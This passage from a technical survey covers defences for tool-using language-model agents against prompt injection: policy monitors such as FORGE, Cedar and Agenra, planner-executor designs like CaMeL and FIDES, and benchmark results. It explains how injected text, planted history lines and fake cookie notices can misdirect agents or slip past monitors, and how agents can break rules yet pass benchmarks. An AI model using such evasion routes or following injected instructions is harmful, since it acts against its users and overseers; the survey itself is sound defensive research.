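Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is much easier to attack than current ones. They ran each configuration five times on the later version of the benchmark, which has 949 attacks. All the configurations below use a simple prompting defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added to the repeated request | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
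|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with information-flow control | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, forbids any consequential action once untrusted content has entered the agent's context. The office agent could read the vendor's report but could not then email anyone, so unsurprisingly two thirds of the tasks fail. The comparison is a little unfair to FIDES because the test used only its rules, with AgentDojo's standard agent. FIDES normally also hides some tool results from the model to keep untrusted content out of its context.

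The provenance rules apply to individual arguments instead. They check whether the user requested this kind of action, and whether the destination or target comes from the user's request or another approved source. The agent can therefore send the email after reading the report, as long as the address comes from an approved source.

Some requests need more elaborate rules. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name appears only in a listing that the agent retrieves, along with the names of all the other files. The policy therefore finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the deletion, a new listing would show the second-largest file as the largest, so another rule prevents a second deletion by denying the action if a different file is largest in any listing in the context.

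AgentDojo overstates the number of attacks that got past these rules. The 0.9% is 43 of 4,745 runs. In 33 of them, FORGE had blocked every call the attacker wanted, but AgentDojo still counted the attack as successful. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, and FORGE doesn't check replies. The policy itself had a gap that showed up only in runs without the repeated request. In three of those runs, the agent booked an expensive hotel for the attacker because no rule compared the hotel with the user's price limit and preferred rating.

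The loss of utility is more serious. FORGE's rules stop the agent from completing about a fifth of the tasks the user asked for, and a denial often makes the task fail. Of the 151 harmless runs with at least one denial, only 36 succeeded. The plain list of tools does surprisingly well, with 73.4% utility and a 3.1% attack success rate. That attack success rate probably understates the risk, though, because AgentDojo's attackers have fixed goals, many of which need a tool that the user's task doesn't. An attacker who knew about the list would pick a goal that the permitted tools can achieve.

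FORGE did better on τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer requests under long written rules about matters such as bookings and refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated the rules for an airline and a shop into Datalog and ran three models four times on each of 164 tasks. The agents had the written rules in their prompts both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. The airline gain came mostly from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

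Blocking actions helped agents succeed because they sometimes added luggage that the customer hadn't asked for or tried to cancel tickets that didn't qualify, and a denial with an explanation let them correct the mistake before it reached the database. The policy for such a business also stays the same from one customer to the next, so experts can write it once and improve it, whereas AgentDojo's tasks are closer to what a personal assistant faces, with a new purpose each time.

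An agent can succeed on τ²-Bench while breaking the rules, because the benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database. In 17 of the shop runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, which the rules forbid, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once on the airline tasks, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds measured at the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured at the agent. Denials add more time, since the agent has to reason again. On AgentDojo, the mean run took 7.7 seconds with the provenance rules and 5.9 seconds without them.

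### What expressive power costs

People who write a policy usually want to check it before an agent acts on it. They might ask whether the policy could ever allow an email with an attachment, or whether a new version allows anything that the old one didn't. These questions become harder to answer as the policy language becomes more expressive.

Progent can answer the second question automatically. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise it is an expansion. For each tool, Progent checks the formula

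∀v: Φ<sub>P′</sub>(v) ⇒ Φ<sub>P</sub>(v)

where v stands for the arguments and Φ<sub>P</sub>(v) means that P allows the call with those arguments. An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, searches for a counterexample, meaning a call that P′ allows and P does not. If P allows emails to the vendor's domain and P′ only to Alice's address there, no counterexample exists. If P′ allows all addresses, the solver finds one. A policy that drops one permission and gains another also counts as an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions. Cedar, Amazon's language for permissions in ordinary software, also keeps its rules simple enough for automatic analysis.

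FORGE can't offer automatic comparison for all of its policies. Evaluating a policy always finishes because it involves only one finite graph, but comparing two policies means considering possible graphs of every size. For recursive Datalog in general, no algorithm can decide whether one program derives everything that another does. Palumbo and colleagues suggest more limited checks, such as searching for redundant rules or for contradictions between `Allow` and `Deny`, and acknowledge that these may miss problems in recursive policies. People can still prove particular properties of a particular policy, as Tether does.

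Python functions make analysis even harder. Tiffany and colleagues note that languages designed for analysis restrict conditions on data to simple comparisons. They dropped this restriction because Sapien evaluates its predicates only while the agent runs. An analyst can still confirm that no email precedes the contact lookup by treating each predicate as an unknown yes or no, but has to read the Python code to find out who could receive the email.

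FORGE follows influence through any number of steps, but it has no built-in notion of time, so users must compare timestamps themselves to enforce a rule like "only within 24 hours of approval." *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) uses a temporal logic in which such time limits are part of the language.

A sensible compromise is to put a simple policy around a more expressive one, so that people can analyse the outer policy thoroughly and accept less certainty about the inner one. Progent already supports layered policies. If an organization's general policy forbids a call, the call stays blocked even if the task's policy allows it.

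### Where "sensitive" comes from

The derivation for the leaked prices began with the fact `SensitiveInput(prices)`, which FORGE had only because someone labeled the file or wrote a rule that everything in a certain folder is sensitive. If nobody does this, the monitor can't derive `HasSecret(email)`, and the figures go to the vendor even though the policy forbids it.

This is because Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false. Omitting a fact that leads to a denial, such as sensitivity, therefore makes the policy too permissive, while omitting one that prevents a denial, such as approval, makes it too restrictive.

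Kekatos and colleagues ran into the second problem when they applied general rules to recorded AgentDojo runs. One of the rules was that a destructive action requires an earlier approval:

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The symbol □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "at some moment up to now". The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The logic could express the right condition, but AgentDojo's recordings don't contain the approvals needed to evaluate it. As a result, every risky type of action broke a rule, and a list of suspicious keywords would have done as well. On the banking tasks, where legitimate users also move money, the rules flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

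AgentSpec's checks have the same dependence. One of its example rules requires confirmation for a bank transfer unless `is_to_family_member` is true. When a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the rule is only as reliable as the list of relatives, or the model, that the function uses to decide whether Bob is family.

"Appropriate" is harder to define than "sensitive" because it depends on the file, the purpose and the audience. For example, a summary for the vendor may be appropriate if it includes delivery dates, but not if it includes a rival's prices. A policy author can replace the word with narrower tests, such as whether the text contains a figure from the price list, but a vague hint about the rival's prices would pass that test. Tiffany and colleagues accept that in general no policy allows only appropriate behaviour. Where code can't decide, Sapien can send a yes-or-no question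 to a language model. FORGE's rules can also call a model. The model's answer may be wrong, even though the rule that uses it is exact.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) starts from facts with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a file is confidential, and carries them through the Datalog rules to the action under review. This is better than rounding every guess to yes or no because it keeps some of the uncertainty. Somebody still has to supply the initial probabilities and decide how much risk is acceptable.

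Facts taken from the agent's own history also need protection, because attackers can write part of that history. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, a single planted line made a simple check of where values came from miss 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the specific lookup that produced it prevented these misses without adding false alarms. The office agent would therefore accept an address as Alice's only if the contact lookup returned it, even if the report it is summarising lists a different one under her name.

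## Separating the planner from the executor

The policies described so far restrict an agent that has already read untrusted text, so an attacker may be choosing the actions that the monitor checks. Another approach is to have a planner choose the steps from the user's request alone, before the agent reads anything untrusted. An executor then carries out those steps on untrusted data but cannot change them. The vendor's report can still affect what an email contains, but it can't make the agent send an extra email.

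### From two models to a program

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the following happens:

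1. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model handles only variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches it. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may pass back a choice from a fixed set of categories if software confirms that the answer is one of them.

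Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also let an attacker misdirect the assistant without changing its plan. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

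Researchers at Google DeepMind described this gap in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to close it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model translates the request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks which values each new value came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. The quarantined model becomes a function that the program can call. It can be a small model on the user's computer, in which case the company that hosts the planner receives the request but none of the user's documents.

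### The office agent under CaMeL

For the request "summarise the vendor report and send it to Alice", the planner might write this program:

```
files   = search_files("vendor report")
report  = read_file(files[0])
summary = query_quarantined_llm("Summarise: " + report)
alice   = lookup_contact("Alice")
send_email(to=alice.email, subject="Vendor report",
           body=summary, attachments=[])
```

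CaMeL's provenance labels, which it calls capabilities, record where a value came from and who may read it. Suppose that the purchasing team and the vendor's Alice both have access to the report, and that the lookup returns the vendor's Alice. The main labels are then:

| Value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | The program | Anyone |
| `report` | The vendor | Purchasing team, vendor's Alice |
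| `summary` | The vendor, the quarantined model | Purchasing team, vendor's Alice |
| `alice.email` | The company's address book | Company staff |

A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people who may read every input may read the result. Before the email leaves, the interpreter runs the policy for `send_email`, a short Python function that could check two things:

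- The address must come from the user or the address book. It does.
- The recipient must be allowed to read the body and the attachments. Alice may read the report, so she may read the summary.

The interpreter therefore sends the email. If the program had also put figures from the confidential price list into the summary, only people with access to both files could read it. That excludes Alice, so the policy would deny the email.

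The address check closes the gap in the two-model design. If the user had written "Alice's address is in the report", the program would have used the quarantined model to extract the address, and the vendor would be among its sources. The check would fail even if the address was genuine, and CaMeL could ask the user to decide. Somebody still has to write and maintain such policies, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can.

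CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check before the program starts. They translate the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram whose states are points in the program and whose arrows are possible next steps. A model checker then searches every path for violations of rules such as

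AG(call_send_email → recipient_trusted)

where AG means "in every state on every path". The version that takes Alice's address from the report breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before any tool runs and send the offending path back to the planner as a hint for a repair. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, which keeps the diagram finite but can cause it to reject safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values or on lists of readers still have to wait until the program runs.

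*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. That is a good result for a system whose planner never reads a document, although AgentDojo contains few tasks that are hard for such a system.

### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, whose planner chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent, without needing a complete plan. The labels on what the planner has read so far determine which calls it may make.

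This requires a rule for passing labels through a language model. An ordinary program shows which inputs went into which output, but a model mixes everything in its context, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating those influences as an open research challenge. FIDES therefore takes the same cautious option as Tether. If the context contains messages with labels ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the output gets their combined label:

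ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

A single untrusted email therefore makes every later decision untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions, as it did in the FORGE tests.

Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method from earlier research. It estimates which messages affected an answer and then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs only their labels, because the model received nothing else. FIDES could use this method, but the version that they tested keeps untrusted text out of the context instead:

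1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the context.
2. If a part would raise the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The planner can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts later actions.

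The last step lets the office agent under FIDES open the report, discover the annex and decide to read that too, which it could not do under CaMeL. Under a strict policy, however, it could then no longer send the email.

Narrower answers reduce this problem. Suppose the agent has to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner needs only a yes or no from the quarantined model, and a separate query can copy the date and participants straight into the calendar call. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a decision based on one untrusted bit, which can hardly carry an instruction, and reject one based on untrusted free text. However, twenty yes-or-no answers can select among about a million sequences of actions, so a careful policy would also limit how many the planner may read.

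Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without an attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the utility lost to the policy, except on travel tasks, where the policy permits many tools even after the agent has read untrusted text. On those tasks, the variables mostly led GPT-4o to make mistakes. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures are inherent in the policy. For example, a banking task may tell the agent to read a bill and pay it, but reading the bill makes the payment an untrusted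 decision.

No attack succeeded with the policy switched on, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent, which had no policy. But the labels were unusually accurate, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear, whereas a company that installs FIDES has to guess where attackers can write.

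### What the separation guarantees

In CaMeL, untrusted content cannot add a step to the program, even if the quarantined model follows all of the attacker's instructions, because that model can only return a value. This guarantee requires that the interpreter work correctly and that no untrusted text reach the planner. Unlike a low attack success rate, it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. *SPA* (2026) extends the design to agents that keep files between requests. Its planner receives a description of each stored file but not the contents, and its interpreter cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

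Content can still corrupt a value. The vendor could hide a sentence in the report that makes the quarantined model leave a price rise out of the summary, and the email would pass every check. A policy could require the email's body to come only from trusted sources, but then the agent could not email a summary of a vendor's report.

A value can also be wrong when its labels show no trace of an attack, because labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of a maintenance agent that reports that a healthy machine has three cycles of life left. The agent is allowed to make that call, and the number comes from an approved source, but acting on it wastes an expensive part.

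The choice of actions can also leak information. If a program emails Alice only when a confidential file mentions her company, she learns something from receiving the email, even if it contains no text from the file. The guarantee Costa and colleagues give for FIDES covers direct copying of confidential data but not such inferences, because preventing them would mean forbidding most useful actions once the agent has read anything confidential.

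The planner can also misread the request. The office agent's program settles the ambiguities in the request without asking the user. It takes the first file in the search results, attaches nothing and looks up "Alice" without specifying which one. Isolating the planner protects it from attackers but also hides information that would correct its guesses. It has to write the program before anyone opens the address book, so it can't notice two Alices there and ask which one the user meant, as a colleague would.

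The planner therefore already translates an ambiguous sentence into a program with exact semantics, and that program limits what the agent can do, much as a policy does. If the translation is wrong, even a perfect interpreter will carry out the wrong program.

### A trusted source is not authorization

The two Alices also show a limit of provenance labels. Both addresses come from the company's address book, so a rule about sources has to accept both, even though the user authorized only one.

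Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". It can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document planted by an insider. Their monitor, IntentFlow, sits between an ordinary planner and its tools. It first has a model turn the request into an intent contract, a list of the action, recipients, files and other targets that the user authorized. Then it checks every argument that determines whom or what a call reaches. For an argument a with value v, intent I and provenance policy P, the rule is

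safe(a) ⇔ IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

where the role says what the argument controls, such as the recipient of an email.

The test for this problem had 50 attacked tasks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material. In one, the user asks the agent to write to their manager, and the planner picks the legal team's address from the directory. A monitor that checked only provenance executed all 50 wrong calls. IntentFlow executed none of them and completed all 50 harmless tasks.

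However, the intent contracts came from an oracle, meaning that the benchmark supplied the correct answers. The experiment usefully shows that provenance alone misses these errors completely, but it is much less surprising that a monitor catches wrong values when it is given the right ones. Ameur and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write the contracts for 400 tasks in their main benchmark, and none of the monitor's decisions changed. They say this shows that the benchmark isn't a hard test of the extraction step, and they don't report how accurate the contracts were.

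IntentFlow also relies on a hand-made directory to resolve phrases such as "my manager". If that directory linked "Alice" to the colleague in purchasing, IntentFlow would block the intended email to the vendor's Alice and allow one to the colleague. When Ameur and colleagues tested requests that named services the monitor had to look up, the monitor's strict version completed only 14 of 30 harmless tasks. Asking the user about unresolved names raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly.

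The same study tested an imitation of CaMeL, which blocked all 50 wrong values but also rejected 16 of the 50 harmless tasks. These results are weak evidence about CaMeL itself, because the imitation required every target to appear word for word in the request, whereas a CaMeL policy can accept an address from a trusted directory. With the policy in the office example, CaMeL would complete more of the harmless tasks but would also send the email to the wrong Alice.

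On the main benchmark of 200 attacks, IntentFlow cut the attack success rate from 50.5% with provenance alone to 12.0%. All 24 remaining successes changed the content of a message, event or file, and none changed its destination. An intent contract can list recipients in advance, but not the text of a summary that hasn't been written yet.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Because the plan is fixed, the program in the office example never opens the report's annex, and Alice gets an incomplete summary. A more careful planner could add a branch that reads an annex if the report mentions one. But then the file name comes from the vendor's text, so the policy has to make sure the file isn't the price list.

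Most of this drawback doesn't show up on AgentDojo, where only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such planning. The tasks also include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models tested, and no attack on it succeeded. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded.

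The zero partly reflects the benchmark's design, which selects exactly the tasks that a fixed program can't handle. But logging in when a page requires it is an ordinary task for an assistant. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) notes that fixed plans can fail even without an attacker. If an online service moves to a new address, an agent that can't revise its plan will repeat the same failed call.

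These are also the tasks that other defences protect worst. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests by how much they leave open and ran attacks that adapt to the defence. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. If a user asks an agent to "do what the email asks", the user has told it to follow the email's instructions, whether or not an attacker wrote them. CaMeL therefore loses some utility because it doesn't let strangers choose the agent's actions, and any system that recovers that utility has to let strangers have some influence over those actions.

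One way to do this is to write many more branches in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never receives a screenshot. It writes a program that covers the situations it expects, with calls to a quarantined model that answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the adapted system kept 28% of the undefended agent's performance on the first attempt and 57% when one success in five attempts was enough. The second figure is optimistic for real use, where somebody has to recognise the successful attempt and undo the others. FIDES reached similar success rates on a smaller set of tasks but multiplied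 token use by 29.6, compared with 1.88 for CaMeL, because it sends the whole history to the planner at every step.

Attackers can also exploit a plan's branches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to the approved plan. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data can neither decide which approved branch runs nor set the critical arguments of an action. Branch steering attacks the second property without adding any instructions. Foerster and colleagues found that an advertisement imitating a cookie notice could send an agent to an attacker's website through the plan's own step for dismissing such notices. They added two checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one that asked additional models, but neither reliably stopped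 such attacks. The test left out CaMeL's usual policies because a click at a point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to. An agent with named tools and a policy on their arguments is better able to resist these attacks.

Another reply is to let the user make exceptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent built on top of FIDES. Its planner receives the labels and policies in advance, so it can look for a plan that needs no exceptions. If the agent has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals.

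On AgentDojo with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. With o4-mini and unlimited help, Prudentia completed 73.2% and needed about 19 interventions in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. Fewer interventions are a real saving, but an endorsement is a bigger decision than an approval. A user approving a payment can check the recipient and the amount, whereas a user endorsing an email accepts every action its text may lead to, including any caused by a sentence they overlooked. The experiment assumed that users always decide correctly.

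A planner can also revise its plan without reading a free-text description of the failure. In Kaer (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a system for teams of agents, an agent that fails at a step picks the reason from a fixed list. The planner receives only that reason and repairs the rest of the plan with a fixed set of operations. The new plan must still satisfy the original policy, which lists the capabilities that the user selected for the task. A malicious agent can therefore trigger a repair but can't describe the repair it wants.

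Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on tasks that require replanning, with attacks aimed at the replanning itself. They compared it with ControlValve, an earlier defence that replans only within limits set at the start, and with Magentic-One, which has no defence:

| | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Harmless tasks completed, Sol | Harmless tasks completed, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
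| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | – | – |

This is the best evidence so far that an agent can change its plan without giving an attacker control over the change. However, it comes from the developers' own benchmark, where Kaer still let through roughly one attack in ten. Most of those attacks used the agents' ordinary outputs, which Kaer passes to later steps without checking. In a separate comparison, adding a language model to check each output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8%, but this means relying on a model's judgement again.

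The office agent would have the same problem. If the list of reasons included "information missing", the agent that summarises the report could choose that reason, and the planner could add a step to read another file. But the name of that file would still have to come from the vendor's report.

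## What has been proved about monitors

Kaer's developers measured its security by counting blocked attacks, the kind of evidence Anderson distrusted. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers have proved several such results about monitors.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, which checked Tether's proofs, is a proof assistant, like Isabelle and Rocq. To prove something about a monitor, researchers write its decision procedure as a mathematical function. They then state a theorem about it, such as "for every policy and every request, if a rule forbids the request, the result is a denial". A person or an AI system writes the proof, and the proof assistant checks each step.

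An error in the proof itself is very unlikely to survive, because a small part of the program, its kernel, does the final checking. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, chose Lean for its policy language Cedar partly because users need to trust only this kernel. The larger risk is that the theorem doesn't fit the real system. Theorems about monitors have the form

assumption 1 ∧ … ∧ assumption n ⇒ property

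The advice in the FAQ of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, also applies to monitors: "If you are worried about the proof, be worried about the assumptions". Proofs about monitors usually assume complete mediation, meaning that every action the monitor is supposed to check passes through it. If a tool can reach the mail server without going through the monitor, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that system. For programs in a language that offers no way around the monitor, *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) proves complete mediation in Rocq, with the set of policies as an input.

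seL4 is the best-known precedent for this kind of work. It is a microkernel, the minimal core of an operating system that keeps programs apart, and in 2009 its developers finished a proof that its C code always behaves as its specification requires. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the system. It took 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each verified line of C, and the whole project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. seL4's *Fact Sheet* now lists 1.3 million lines of proof and no violation of a verified property since 2009.

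So a kernel can meet Anderson's requirement of complete analysis if it is small, though the proof takes a great deal of work. GCOS III, which Anderson considered hopeless, was more than twenty times as large. The proofs about agent monitors take much less work, mainly because they cover less of the running system.

### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Each Cedar policy permits or forbids something, and names who may do what to which resource. Two policies for the office agent could look like this:

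```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office",
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource in Group::"vendorContacts"
);
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendEmail",
  resource
) when { context.attachmentCount > 0 };
```

The agent may email the vendor's contacts, and nobody may send attachments. For a request q, Cedar's decision rule is

allow(q) ⇔ (some permit policy holds for q) ∧ (no forbid policy holds for q)

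Cedar allows an email to the vendor's Alice without an attachment. If the agent attaches the report, both policies apply and Cedar denies the email. Cedar also denies an email to the Alice in purchasing, because neither policy applies.

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- If any forbid policy holds, the result is a denial.
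- If no permit policy holds, the result is a denial.
- If the result is "allow", some permit policy holds.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar saves time by evaluating only the policies that could apply to a request, and this shortcut never changes the decision.
- A policy that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error, such as a comparison between a number and a name.
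- Every function in the model finishes.

The first four follow almost directly from the decision rule, which takes only a few lines of Lean. The validator took 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. It matters because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. An error in a permit policy only blocks something, but an error in a forbid policy removes a ban. If the author of the second policy above had misspelled `attachmentCount`, Cedar would skip the policy and let the attachment be sent. The validator catches this if the author has supplied a schema, a list of the attributes that exist. This theorem does not rule out errors that are not type errors, such as arithmetic overflow.

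These proofs concern the model, which has 1,673 lines. Applications run a separate program of 15,693 lines in Rust. It is longer because it includes optimizations, more helpful error messages and some parts that the model leaves out. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against proving the Rust code correct because the available tools couldn't handle enough of the language. They also decided against running code generated from Lean, since few programmers could maintain it. Instead, they compare the two versions by differential random testing:

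1. A generator makes up a schema, then data that fits the schema, then policies and requests that refer to the data.
2. The test program gives the same input to the Lean model and the Rust program.
3. If the answers differ, at least one of the two has a bug.

The order in the first step matters because policies generated independently of the data would mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would then exercise little besides the error handling. Each test runs for six hours a day, and most process millions of inputs in that time.

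Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, including an endless loop that tests would probably have missed. Random testing uncovered 21 more. Ten were disagreements between the Rust program and the model, eight were in code that reads or prints policies, and three let policies pass the validator and then cause a type error. This is good evidence that the testing works and that a proved design does not guarantee a correct program. The code that reads policies has no Lean model, so the theorems cover only what happens after Cedar has parsed a policy.

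Cedar's newest proofs concern questions about policies, such as whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes how to translate such questions into formulas for an SMT solver. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved in Lean that the translation is correct and that every counterexample corresponds to a real request. The solver must still be trusted. Once the framework was built, modelling five analyses and proving them correct took one work day. A demonstration tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in the policies of three of eight example applications.

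### Agenra: permissions that run out

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can enforce a limit of one email only if the application counts the emails. The monitor in *Agenra* tracks usage itself, giving each permission a quota, normally one. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor deducts one use from the first permission that matches and has quota left. It does this for two lists, one from the user and one from the application, and both must cover the call. It deducts the use before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have had an effect. An error at the mail server can therefore use up the office agent's quota of one email.

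Quotas make policies surprisingly hard to change. Suppose the agent must delete two temporary files, A and B, and the policy has these permissions:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

Someone then widens the first permission to "delete A or B, once".

| Deletions in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed | B denied |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
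| A, then A | Second denied | Both allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission, because it now matches and comes first. When the agent then asks to delete B, only the second permission is left, and it covers only A. The wider policy therefore blocks a legitimate task. It also allows the agent to delete A twice, which could destroy a new file later saved under the same name. Comparing single calls, as Progent does, would not reveal a difference, because both policies allow each deletion on its own.

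Adam Barth and John Mitchell proved in 2006, for licences to play digital media, that no rule for choosing which permission to use up as each action happens can always avoid blocking a task that the permissions originally allowed. Suppose an agent has one permission for A or B and another for A or C, each usable once, and it begins with A. If the monitor uses up the first permission, the agent can no longer do B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can no longer do C. The permissions allowed either A then B or A then C, but the monitor has to choose before the agent's next action shows which task it is doing.

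*Agenra* therefore separates two questions about a revision. Let Adm(P) be the set of call sequences that the monitor admits under policy P. A revision from P to P′ preserves existing work if

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

It is safe if Adm(P′) contains no forbidden sequence. Neither property implies the other. For example, adding a second permission to delete A at the end of the original list preserves all existing work but also lets the agent delete A twice.

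To prove preservation for sequences of any length, a Python program first proposes a relation between the usage counts under the old and new policies. Lean then checks that the relation holds at the start, and that whenever the old permissions allow a call, the new ones allow it too and the relation still holds afterwards. Preservation follows by induction, without having to trust the Python program. The widened policy fails this check after one step, because once the agent has deleted A, the old permissions still allow a call on B and the new ones don't. Some changes, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end, always pass.

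The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the method, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved existing work and 30 didn't. Lean certified all 21 and none of the 30. The theorem predicts that none of the 30 would be certified. Certifying all 21 is more informative, because the method may reject harmless changes. Since the researchers made up the revisions, the result doesn't show how often the method would succeed on changes to real products.

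The one real change tested came from Dyad, an AI tool for building apps, which had raised its free quota from five messages to ten. Lean certified the change. But Dyad refunds failed messages and resets the quota after a while, and the formal model includes neither. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages within one quota period.

Unlike Cedar, Agenra runs its compiled Lean functions in the live monitor, so there is no second version of those functions to compare. The Python code around them translates the policies, passes on the calls and runs the tools, and nobody has proved it correct. It also protects the monitor only from an agent that stays within the official interface. An agent that can run arbitrary code in the same Python process could interfere with the monitor, which would violate Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

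### PlanTERS: what an injection adds

A proof that a monitor follows its rules does not show how much an attacker can still gain from a prompt injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) addresses this question with a framework called PlanTERS, which covers agents that, like CaMeL, follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted.

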